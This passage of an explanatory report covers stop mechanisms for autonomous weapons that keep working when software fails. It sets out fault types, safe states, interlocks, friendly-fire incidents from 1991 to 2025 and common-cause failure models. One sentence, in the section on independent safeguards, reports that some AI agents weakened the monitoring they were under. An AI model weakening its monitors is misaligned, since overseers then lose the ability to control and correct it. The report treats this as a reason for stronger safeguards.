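# Designing shutdown mechanisms for autonomous weapons that survive software faults

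## What a stop mechanism has to do

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. Some warships carry guns of this kind to shoot down incoming missiles, and some drones circle over an area until they detect a target and dive on it. A stop mechanism is anything that ends or prevents such a weapon's firing, arming or movement. A person, a separate monitoring unit or a limit built into the weapon can trigger it. Designing one is difficult because software runs most of the weapon, and software can crash, hang or miscalculate. A stop button that sends a message to the control program won't work if that program has frozen, because the program can't process the message.

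The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). Under this policy, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that an operator can override still counts if it needs no further input to attack. The policy excludes mines, unarmed vehicles and munitions that an operator steers by hand. It covers a homing missile fired at a tank that a soldier chose, but classes the missile as "semi-autonomous". That distinction matters less for designing a stop than it does for lawyers, because the homing missile can also go astray after the soldier can no longer control it.

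Other countries need not use the American wording. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that no agreed international definition exists. Much of the debate classifies weapons by the human's role. An operator is "in the loop" when selecting the targets, "on the loop" when watching and able to halt the weapon, and "out of the loop" when the weapon acts alone. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely conflate such categories. The American text may change soon. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, though none appears to have been published by early December.

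A stop mechanism exists to prevent unintended engagements. The Department of Defense defines these as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. An unintended engagement can happen without any equipment failing. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, describes ordering an Army Ranger platoon to fire during a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts put the enemy close by, the snipers reported movement and the machine-gun team confirmed it. The platoon fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. All the sources had agreed, which is a reason for caution about designs that let a weapon fire because all its sensors agree.

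Weapons that fire on their own have existed for decades. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, cites the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that defends ships, and a system that defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, and argues that the record of such systems shows a need for safeguards against premature fire and the killing of civilians or friendly troops. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found that most weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves were defensive. Humans supervised them, and the designers meant them to fire alone only when an attack left people too little time to respond. Under the American definition, the operators of an operator-supervised weapon can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". But if the weapon fires alone because people are too slow to respond,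 they may also be too slow to stop its first shots.

Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of only one offensive type, the loitering munition, which is the circling drone described above. The military's plans have since grown. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach its first working capability by October 1, 2027, according to a memo reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

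### One engagement, from sensing to impact

Operators might send an uncrewed aircraft carrying one small guided missile to patrol a rectangle of ground for two hours and attack artillery there.

The aircraft's cameras and radar first feed a program that tracks and labels objects. Stopping is easy at this stage because the aircraft has not released anything, and the operator can call it home or a time limit can end the patrol. Bad information also enters at this stage. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that automatic target recognition got rapidly worse in cluttered surroundings and poor weather.

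The program next matches a tracked object against the permitted kind of target and selects it for attack. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that this software should itself count as a weapon system, whatever drone or missile carries out the attack. A separate unit can still veto the selection. The Department of Defense requires a weapon to end an engagement or return to the operator for further input if it cannot complete the engagement within the time and area its commander intended.

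Then the control computer sends a firing command, an electrical signal to the launcher. After that, a software correction may come too late, but hardware between the computer and the launcher can still block the signal. This is the last point at which a stop can keep the munition in the launcher.

After launch, the missile runs on its own battery and computer, so cutting the power on the aircraft no longer affects it. An operator may be able to divert it if it carries a radio link. Otherwise, only its built-in limits still apply.

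A missile arms in flight. Its fuze, the device that keeps the main charge from exploding too early, removes its barriers once it has sensed a genuine launch and the missile is clear of the people who fired it. A missile that fails before this point should fall as a fast, heavy object with its charge unexploded, which is still dangerous to anyone underneath but far less so than a detonation.

After a missile arms, the remaining choices are to steer it toward empty ground or, if it is built for it, to end its flight early. Either must be done before impact. At 300 metres a second, a missile fired from three kilometres away hits ten seconds after launch, and part of that time passes before it arms.

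Other weapons go through the same events in a different order or at a different pace. A loitering munition launches first and searches for its target afterwards, so a lock on the launcher protects the launch crew but not the people under the munition's flight path an hour later. A gun's rounds hit within a second or two of firing and nobody can recall them, so stopping a gun means preventing the next shot.

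Designers spread their protection over these points in layers:

- A firing-path interlock sits between the control computer and the gun or launcher and blocks the firing signal unless a separate condition holds.
- Fuze safety keeps the warhead from exploding before a real launch has taken place and the munition has reached a safe distance.
- Re-safing returns an armed or partly armed weapon, after an abort, to a condition in which people can approach it.
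- A runtime monitor is a simple, separate unit that watches the control software and overrides it when it is about to cross a limit.
- Command termination lets a person end a vehicle's flight or movement by radio, through a receiver that has no other job.
- Built-in limits, such as a maximum flight time or a battery that runs down, end the mission with no command from anyone.

### Four kinds of software fault

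Hall observes that autonomous weapons inherit the failures of any software-dependent system and add others that grow with their complexity. The term "software failure" is too broad to guide the design of a stop mechanism, because a mechanism that handles one kind of fault perfectly may not detect another.

A sentry vehicle with a machine gun could have a watchdog timer, a common protection against a control program that crashes or hangs. The timer is a counter in separate hardware that counts down continuously. The control program resets it several times a second, and if the count reaches zero, the watchdog cuts power to the firing circuit.

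Suppose first that the program crashes while the vehicle is tracking a passing truck. It stops resetting the watchdog timer, the count runs out and the firing circuit loses power, as the designers intended.

Suppose instead that the program switches the gun on for a short burst, then sticks in an endless loop just before the instruction that would switch it off. The output that controls the gun keeps its last value, so the gun keeps firing. The watchdog cuts the power if its resets come from the stuck part of the program, because they stop. If they come from another routine that is still running, the count never reaches zero. Even when the watchdog works, a gun firing 75 rounds a second, roughly the rate of a modern Phalanx, fires about 37 more rounds during a half-second countdown. The same fault in the operator's display can leave a "safe" light on when the weapon is not safe.

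The third kind is a wrong but well-formed command. For example, the program may run on schedule while an error in converting between two map grids shifts every target 400 metres east. Its order to turn and fire the gun has the right format, comes from the right sender and passes the arithmetic check for garbled messages. The program also keeps resetting the watchdog, which tests only whether the program is running. Catching this fault takes information from outside the program, such as a separate sensor that measures where the barrel points and a list of directions in which it must never fire. An enemy can produce the same symptom by feeding the sensors false signals. Hall thinks autonomous systems are more exposed to this than people, because the systems lack the common sense and general frame of reference that a person would use to judge faulty data.

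Last, the program may correctly implement a bad specification. The specification for the sentry vehicle forbids it to fire when it is outside its patrol area, and the programmers implement that rule correctly. The vehicle then stands ten metres inside the boundary and shoots at a figure well beyond it, because nobody specified that the target had to be inside as well. No component has malfunctioned, and tests drawn from the specification all pass. A second monitoring unit might also allow the shot if its designers worked from the same specification. That would be a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables two supposedly separate protections. Machine learning makes this fault harder to distinguish from the previous one. When a recognition program has learned from examples what a howitzer looks like, there may be no written rule that would show its answer to be an error.

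The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, to include human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as coding errors.

### Why "off" is not always safe

The watchdog in these examples cuts power to the firing circuit. This works well for a machine gun on a parked vehicle, but cutting power to a whole weapon can be a terrible choice.

If a small drone with four rotors loses power, it drops more or less straight down, while one with wings glides and lands in an unplanned spot. Either may be carrying a warhead, and loss of power does not necessarily disarm it. Arming moves barriers out of the way, and they may not move back when the power fails, so a munition can lie on the ground with a flat battery and still be armed. It may be harder to deal with than a powered one because it can no longer report its condition. Shutting down a defensive weapon can also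 be dangerous. If a ship's gun shuts down on a suspected fault while a missile is closing in, the crew loses its protection when it needs it most. American policy allows for this. Under that policy, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, not reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

A designer has to name a safe state, the condition the weapon should enter when something goes wrong, for each phase of use. In storage, the weapon should have no power and every barrier in place. During launch, the safe state changes within a fraction of a second, because once a rocket motor is burning, holding the missile on its rail may be worse for the crew than letting it go unarmed. In flight, the safe state for an armed aircraft is usually to keep flying under control, with its weapons locked, toward a place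 where it can come down without hurting anyone. On return, the aircraft has to be in a condition that the ground crew can confirm before they touch it.

An autonomous weapon should have separate stops for firing and movement. If the operator can only switch off the whole aircraft, preventing it from firing also means making it fall.

### Fail-safe, interlock and single-point failure

Engineers call a design fail-safe if a failed part or a loss of power leaves it harmless. For example, air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a burst hose applies them. A firing circuit can work the same way if current flows only while a healthy unit actively holds a switch closed. The term applies to individual functions, so a drone's firing circuit can be fail-safe even though its rotors cannot stop harmlessly at 200 metres. Fail-safe design also does little to stop wrong but well-formed commands, which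 can occur when no part has failed and the power is on.

An interlock, such as the door switch on a microwave oven, physically prevents an action unless a separate condition holds. On an armed aircraft, a switch in the landing gear can keep weapons from releasing while the wheels are carrying the aircraft's weight, even if the computer commands a release. An interlock can stop a wrong command, but only when the condition it checks is not met. Once the aircraft is airborne, the landing-gear switch will not prevent an attack, whether the target is a howitzer or a hospital.

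A single-point failure is one fault that can cause the harm by itself. If the same computer selects the target, checks whether firing is allowed and drives the firing signal, one error in that computer can both start an unintended engagement and disable the check against it. To find such points, an analyst assumes that each component in turn does the worst thing it can, and checks whether the weapon is still prevented from firing.

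The stop mechanism itself has to go through the same exercise, both for failing to stop the weapon and for stopping it by mistake. One broken wire must not disable the mechanism. But if one broken wire can trigger it, the aircraft falls or the ship loses its gun, and an enemy who learns to send the stop signal can cause the same loss at will. The White House memorandum of June 2026 requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It also requires that no adversary or commercial company have the power to disable that AI.

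## Incidents in which weapons hit friendly forces or would not stop

Since 1991, several automated weapons have hit friendly forces or moved when they should have stayed still. Crews operated most of them, so few were strictly autonomous. These incidents are still the best public evidence on how stop mechanisms perform, because in each one a machine was doing part of the job and nothing stopped it in time.

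Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, offers a way to compare systems by their "damage potential", the harm each could do before a person corrects it. This depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the failure lasts before correction. Scharre argues that a weapon that waits for approval before each engagement has a natural fail-safe, because its operator can halt it after the first mistake. Without that wait, a weapon could, at worst, keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

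### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based missile system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and its crew can launch a missile at anything the computer labels a threat. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado, a two-seat jet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how it was shot down. At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, the Tornado was descending through almost 18,000 feet towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles detected it. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's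 crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code, but received no answer. The crew fired a missile in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and it killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

The criteria programmed into the Patriot's computer were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq, and it did not blame a malfunction. The program had correctly implemented a bad specification, as in the sentry-vehicle example.

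The board concluded, however, that the Tornado's IFF transponder, which sends the reply, had a fault, most likely a failed power supply. Some power failures of this kind gave the crew no warning. Ground staff had tested the transponder before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. Engineers call this a latent fault, a failure in a protective device that stays hidden until someone tests or needs it. A reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented both the classification and the launch.

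The battery had a second way to query aircraft, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The board believed this may have made the codes harder to obtain. I am less sure than the board's wording suggests that the codes would have saved the aircraft, since a transponder with no power can't reply in any mode.

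An IFF check is also the opposite of fail-safe. When the Tornado's transponder stopped working, the shot became more likely, because the lack of a reply was one of the signs of an enemy missile. Designers cannot drop that sign, because real enemy missiles never reply either, but they can make a transponder failure visible sooner. After reviewing the inquiry, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended testing the IFF with a control authority after every take-off and adding a cockpit warning for every way the unit can fail.

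Before launch, the crew could stop the engagement by deciding not to fire, and they had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British summary describes no attempt to stop the missile between launch and impact. American investigators found no negligence. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news release, they attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the Patriot's criteria, its crew's training and the routing of the aircraft.

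On April 2, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Two Patriot batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, and soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The official summary did not explain the misidentification or say which procedures the soldiers broke, and the military took more than 20 months to release it, according to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database. In the local television investigation *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004) asked whether chronic problems with the newly upgraded Patriot had contributed, which the official summary leaves open. If the two batteries classified tracks by the same rules, their agreement was not strong confirmation that the jet was a missile.

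The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war. Its public summary adds a third incident, in which the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The Patriots were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, not to shoot at aircraft. The board found that they operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. In Iraq the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

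With so few missiles among so many friendly sorties, even a good classifier is dangerous. If the computer recognised all nine missiles and mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would raise nine true alarms and 41 false ones, and a crew that fired at every alarm would be wrong more than four times in five. The real error rate per sortie was evidently far lower, but the board pointed out that 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in total, so even very rare failures were likely to kill someone.

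The board recommended more operator oversight and control, protected corridors for returning aircraft, and a fix for the encrypted IFF mode, which had also performed poorly in exercises. The Tornado case suggests that oversight alone would not have been enough, because the operators had a minute to veto the launch but got almost all their information from the system they were supposed to check. A return corridor in which the launcher cannot fire without further authorisation would protect aircraft even if the computer mislabelled them or their transponders failed. It would still depend on the aircraft staying inside the corridor and the enemy not learning where it is.

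### The USS Gettysburg in 2024

A ship's crew with better equipment made a similar mistake 21 years later. On December 22, 2024, local time, F/A-18 jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea after strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The cruiser Gettysburg, which directed the group's air defence, mistook them for Houthi cruise missiles and fired two SM-2 missiles at two of the jets. The first jet's crew watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second jet's crew saw the explosion, then saw another missile leave the ship. They lit their afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

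The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy's investigation found both equipment and people at fault. The ship's IFF had failed intermittently, and its data link, which shares the positions of friendly aircraft, kept dropping out. The sailors on duty did not know the IFF was not working. The Washington Times (2025) reported that they had just taken over from another shift.

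Software contributed to the IFF trouble. A Navy officer told reporters that the problem lay in how IFF worked with Aegis, the automated combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, and that it existed "across the board", not just on this cruiser. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. Scharre had warned that every copy of a weapon can carry the same flaw. The investigators still held the captain responsible, because he had enough other information to see that the decision to fire was wrong. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's short official account, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames training, teamwork and weak backup on the cruiser and does not mention software.

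A ceasefire order could have stopped the firing. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to the inquiry quoted in Seck's *Five minutes of chaos*. Other calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. The Gettysburg launched both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. by the inquiry's clock, so a prompt order might have prevented the second launch, but it had perhaps less than a minute to get through. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it. A lock that blocks all further launches after a report of friendly fire, until a person deliberately releases it, would have acted faster than the chain of command. However, if the report was false, the lock would leave the ships exposed during a real missile attack.

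Accounts differ on whether anybody stopped the second missile in flight, and none confirms that a person sent a command. Fox News reported two days later that the Navy was looking into whether the ship had switched off the missile's guidance. The Washington Times wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact". In Seck's account, the aircrew saw its motor burn out and the missile explode in the water.

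Some interceptors can be ordered to destroy themselves, and a Navy test in June 2017 showed the risk in that. According to CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test*, a sailor mistakenly labelled the incoming target as friendly, which triggered the in-flight SM-3 interceptor's self-destruct sequence. The self-destruct mechanism worked as designed, but it acted on wrong information. In a real attack, the same mistake would have let a ballistic missile through.

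In a later case, six American crew members survived an apparent friendly-fire incident over Kuwait in 2026, according to The War Zone's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare*. The report was published the same day and gave no cause, so the case is not yet evidence for or against any kind of shutdown mechanism.

### Phalanx guns in 1991 and 1996

The Phalanx, the ship-defence gun, comes closer to an autonomous weapon, since in automatic mode it fires without waiting for a person.

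On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi shore battery fired two Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a group of allied ships. One fell into the sea. The other flew towards the American battleship Missouri, which launched chaff, radar-reflecting material that draws missiles away. The frigate Jarrett was two or three miles off with its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The gun locked on to the Missouri's chaff and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the battleship, according to Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*. Nobody was hurt. A British destroyer shot down the Silkworm.

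A volunteer-written wiki is weak evidence for the details. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* provides limited official support by listing one Phalanx case among the friendly-fire incidents of that war. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* says that the Jarrett did not fire at the missile, which was out of range. This is consistent with the Jarrett's Phalanx firing at the chaff. The Missouri's own four Phalanxes were also on automatic, but none fired.

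According to the wiki, the gun worked as designed but had no data showing that an ally's decoys were in the air. The crew could have kept it on standby, but then it would not have been ready if the Silkworm came within range. Because the Missouri was moving relative to the gun, protecting the ship would have required a forbidden sector that followed it, updated from shared position data, rather than a fixed list of forbidden directions. Such data can easily disappear, as the Gettysburg's troubles show.

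On June 4, 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, an American A-6E Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri to practise on with its Phalanx gun. The gun locked on to the aircraft instead and set it on fire. Both aviators ejected, and a boat from the destroyer picked them up. A Japanese navy official first suspected a mechanical problem, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996). Japan's investigation later blamed the gunnery officer, who had ordered the gun to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain, who had failed to notice the mistake, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996).

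Stopping the gun therefore depended on a procedure, which failed because one person skipped a step. The gun fired 50 rounds a second, according to a US Navy spokesman cited in The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*.

An interlock could have enforced the step by keeping the gun from firing until the aircraft had passed. How well that would work depends on how far the target was behind the aircraft, which the two governments disputed. American officials put the distance at about 2.5 miles, while a Japanese official said that the tow cable was only 100 metres long. At the aircraft's speed of 340 knots, the target would pass about 23 seconds after the aircraft at the first distance, but little more than half a second after it at the second. No timer would separate the two safely with the short cable, so it would be better to forbid live fire on that tow.

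### The gun at Lohatla

On October 12, 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at the army's Lohatla training centre. The gun was the last in a row of eight, spaced 20 metres apart and all firing at ground targets.

In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota told parliament that the guns were set to manual mode, in which each crew aims at the target and then clamps the barrel. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, it swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots along the row. In manual mode, the clamp replaced the computer that keeps the moving barrels within set boundaries in electric mode.

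Accounts of the burst vary widely. Lekota wrote that it lasted under a second, and Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quotes the minister as saying an eighth of a second. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, gives eight shells in two seconds. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), published the day after the accident, describes a gun that swung through a full circle, fired hundreds of shells and emptied its magazines while an officer tried and failed to shut it down. It gives the rate of fire as 550 rounds a minute. At that rate, the minister's count of 15 to 20 shots would take about two seconds, and an eighth of a second is enough for only one shot, so the two figures can't both be right.

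Designers need to know how long the gun fired because that determines which safeguards could have worked. If it fired for two seconds, nobody could have reached a switch in time, and only a physical barrier limiting the gun's swing or an automatic cut-off could have helped. If it fired hundreds of rounds, it ran for most of a minute, and a working emergency stop would have saved lives. The minister's account is more credible because it came after several days of reports from the unit, while the newspaper printed what people believed on the first evening.

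Explanations of the cause also conflict. Software was suspected early on. Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air defence guns in the 1990s, told the technology news site ITWeb that he found a purely mechanical fault hard to believe. He had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials, knocking down the steel poles put up to restrain it. He had also heard that the manufacturer warned against fully automatic control of this gun. Jim O'Halloran of the defence publisher Jane's thought a "simple mechanical failure" more likely, according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007). He suggested that a jammed shell had gone off, ignited the other ammunition and sent the turret spinning.

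In January 2008 Lekota announced the findings of a military board of inquiry (Semono 2008, *Lekota*). The board found that the connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A similar pin had failed on a gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Engelbrecht reports that the police investigation also blamed a mechanical error and ruled out software and negligence.

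The evidence now favours a mechanical failure. The board found a broken part and the same damage in other guns, whereas the case for a software fault rests on Young's recollection of trials a decade earlier. But outsiders cannot check how the board ruled out a software fault. Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report* says that a later defence minister confirmed the full report was complete but did not publish it. The findings that Lekota announced also give a better explanation of why the gun turned than of why it kept firing while it turned.

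After the findings came out, Young said that the end-stops, solid blocks that limit how far a gun can turn, seemed to have been missing. They would have halted the swing and disconnected the gun's electrical and hydraulic power, whether a failed pin or a software fault had caused it to turn. An opposition member of parliament asked why the gun's static safety pins had not held it. If the end-stops were missing, the gun had a single point of failure, because one broken connection was enough to turn it on its neighbours while it was firing.

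### Drone boats off California

In July 2025, the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one of them stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water, according to an August Reuters report based on videos and interviews. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, built the two boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed.

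Weeks earlier, a support boat had capsized in a separate test and thrown its captain into the water. GMT8 Press' *The US unmanned naval vessel team capsized during training* (2025) says the boat capsized after a sudden acceleration during a tow.

The OECD entry *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) attributes both accidents to AI malfunctions. Among other summaries of the Reuters report, TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) also mentions communication failures and human error, and GMT8 Press mentions interruptions between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. These explanations come from unnamed people familiar with the programme, and the Navy has not published an inquiry that would settle them.

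The press accounts do not establish what emergency stop the boats had or whether anyone pressed it. The collision does show that stopping is not always safe, because the first boat was already lying still in the path of a fast one. When one vehicle in a group fails, the stop mechanism has to make the others slow down or keep clear, and it should do so without relying on the software link that may have caused the trouble. The tow calls for a simpler mechanism, a switch on the boat that disconnects its engine from the computer before people attach a line, so that no stray command can move the boat.

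### Causes and missing evidence

There are eight cases, counting the two drone-boat accidents separately and leaving out Kuwait and the interceptor test. None is a proven example of software failing by itself. In the Tornado, F/A-18 and Missouri cases, the system mistook a friendly aircraft or an ally's chaff for a threat. Investigators blamed the Yuugiri and Gettysburg incidents mainly on human error, although faulty software helped to mislead the Gettysburg's crew. The official finding attributed Lohatla to a mechanical failure. Sources blame the two drone-boat accidents on a mixture of software and human error, but there has been no public inquiry to confirm this.

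The low count for software faults may partly reflect how hard they are to prove. A sheared pin remains as evidence, but a computer can restart with no trace of its error. The defence analyst Helmoed-Römer Heitman told a newspaper that if a computer error was to blame at Lohatla, the reason "might never be found". The best-known case of software injuring people after designers removed the physical safeguards involved the Therac-25, a medical radiation machine.

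Eight cases also can't give a failure rate. Only the Patriot cases have a usable denominator, about 41,000 sorties with two aircraft lost, and it covers only one war. Governments also choose what to release. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, the Navy blacked out parts of the Gettysburg investigation, and accidents that killed nobody on the publishing side may never become public. Successful stops are even harder to find, because a weapon that stops when it should rarely leads to an inquiry. The record therefore can't show which mechanism works most often, and the last column of the table is a judgement about what could have helped.

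| Incident | Type of fault | Stop available | Mechanism that could have limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarrett and Missouri, 1991 | Misclassification of an ally's chaff | Standby mode; the gun was on automatic | Forbidden firing sector that follows friendly ships |
| Yuugiri, 1996 | Human error: early order to fire | Procedure to confirm the aircraft's position, which the gunnery officer skipped | Interlock that blocks firing until the aircraft is clear |
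| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Misclassification, plus a latent transponder fault | Crew's decision not to launch, with about a minute to make it | Protected return corridor; independent check of the track |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Misclassification, plus breaches of launch procedure | Launch procedures, which soldiers violated | Protected return corridor; launch interlock that enforces the procedure |
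| Lohatla, 2007 | Mechanical failure, on the official finding | Barrel clamp, which did not hold the gun; presence of end-stops disputed | End-stops that block the swing and cut the power |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Human error, with IFF, data-link and software faults | Ceasefire order, which did not come for almost five minutes | Automatic hold on launches after a friendly-fire report; confirmed in-flight abort |
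| Drone-boat tow, 2025 | Reported mixture of software and human error | Not established | Switch that disconnects the engine before a tow |
| Drone-boat collision, 2025 | Reported mixture of software and human error | Not established | Separate stop command to all boats; independent collision monitor |

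## Why a second safeguard helps only if it fails independently

The cheapest way to add a stop to the sentry vehicle described earlier would be to write another routine for its control computer. The routine would check for a stop command a hundred times a second and switch the gun off when one arrived. It would probably pass every test, because the computer is usually working properly during tests.

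A stop routine that runs on the same processor as the program it has to stop can fail along with that program. If the operating system crashes, neither runs. If the control program sticks in a high-priority loop, the processor may never run the stop routine. A control program that writes to the wrong part of memory can erase the stop command or damage the routine itself. Memory protection and reserved processor time prevent some of these failures, but both programs still depend on the hardware and operating system that provide these protections. The routine can therefore stop the weapon when a commander changes their mind or a working control program chooses a bad target, but not when the computer fails. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its AI agents had weakened the monitoring they were under, which is another reason to place a stop where the weapon's software cannot write to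 it.

### What two safeguards can share

Moving the stop to its own computer still leaves room for a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such failures can cancel the benefit of having a spare. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, looks for them by grouping components that are alike in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. The designer of a weapon's stop should check at least seven things:

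- Power supply: a dip in voltage that restarts the control computer can restart the monitor as well, so nothing is watching the gun for a few seconds.
- Clock: if one oscillator times both the control program and the watchdog and it slows down, the program runs late and the watchdog's deadline stretches by the same amount.
- Sensor: if both computers take their position from one satellite receiver, a false position can put the vehicle inside its permitted area in both calculations.
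- Data bus, the wiring over which units exchange messages: one faulty unit that transmits without pause can block the stop command along with everything else.
- Compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into machine instructions: a bug in it can put the same error into two programs that different teams wrote.
- Specification: a gap like the one in the sentry vehicle's patrol-area rule can mislead two separate teams.
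- Maintenance crew: a technician who misreads a wiring diagram may connect both cut-off switches wrongly on the same afternoon.

These links are easy to overlook because a block diagram shows the two safeguards as separate boxes, and each safeguard passes its own test as long as the part they share is working.

### The beta-factor model

A short formula shows how much a shared cause matters. Suppose each of two safeguards fails with probability p when needed, and a fraction b of those failures comes from causes that disable both at once. Engineers usually write this fraction as the Greek letter beta, which gives the beta-factor model its name.

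The pair can fail in two ways. A shared cause can disable both, with probability bp. Or each safeguard can fail for a reason of its own. The probability of that is p(1 − b) for one safeguard, so for both it is that number squared. Adding the two gives:

Probability that the pair fails ≈ (p(1 − b))² + bp

The sum is approximate because it counts twice the very rare occasions when both things happen.

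If p = 0.001 and b = 0.05, each safeguard fails once in a thousand demands, and one failure in twenty has a shared cause. The probability that both fail separately on the same demand is 0.00095², or about 0.9 in a million. The probability that a shared cause disables both is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The pair therefore fails on about 51 in a million demands, compared with 1 in a million if the safeguards were fully independent. A shared fraction of 5% makes the pair about fifty times more likely to fail.

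| Arrangement, with p = 0.001 | Failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| One safeguard | 1,000 |
| Two, 5% of failures shared | 51 |
| Three, 5% of failures shared by all | 50 |
| Two, 1% shared | 11 |
| Two, 0.1% shared | 2 |
| Two, fully independent | 1 |

Adding a third copy barely improves reliability, while cutting the fraction of failures that the two safeguards share from 5% to 1% makes the pair nearly five times less likely to fail. A designer with money for one more improvement should usually spend it on separating the two existing safeguards.

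The model is crude because it treats the safeguards as identical and assumes that a shared cause disables all of them. The NRC's *Handbook Vol. 1*, which lists this model, also lists the alpha-factor and multiple-Greek-letter models, which can also represent a cause that disables two safeguards out of three. All such models need an estimate of the fraction of failures that share a cause, and nobody has seen enough failures of a new weapon to measure it. For software, an estimate of 5% can be far too low.

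### Ariane 5: a backup with the same software

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight, on June 4, 1996. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's attitude and movement. One was active, and the other was a running backup with identical hardware and software. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to one line of arithmetic that both systems ran.

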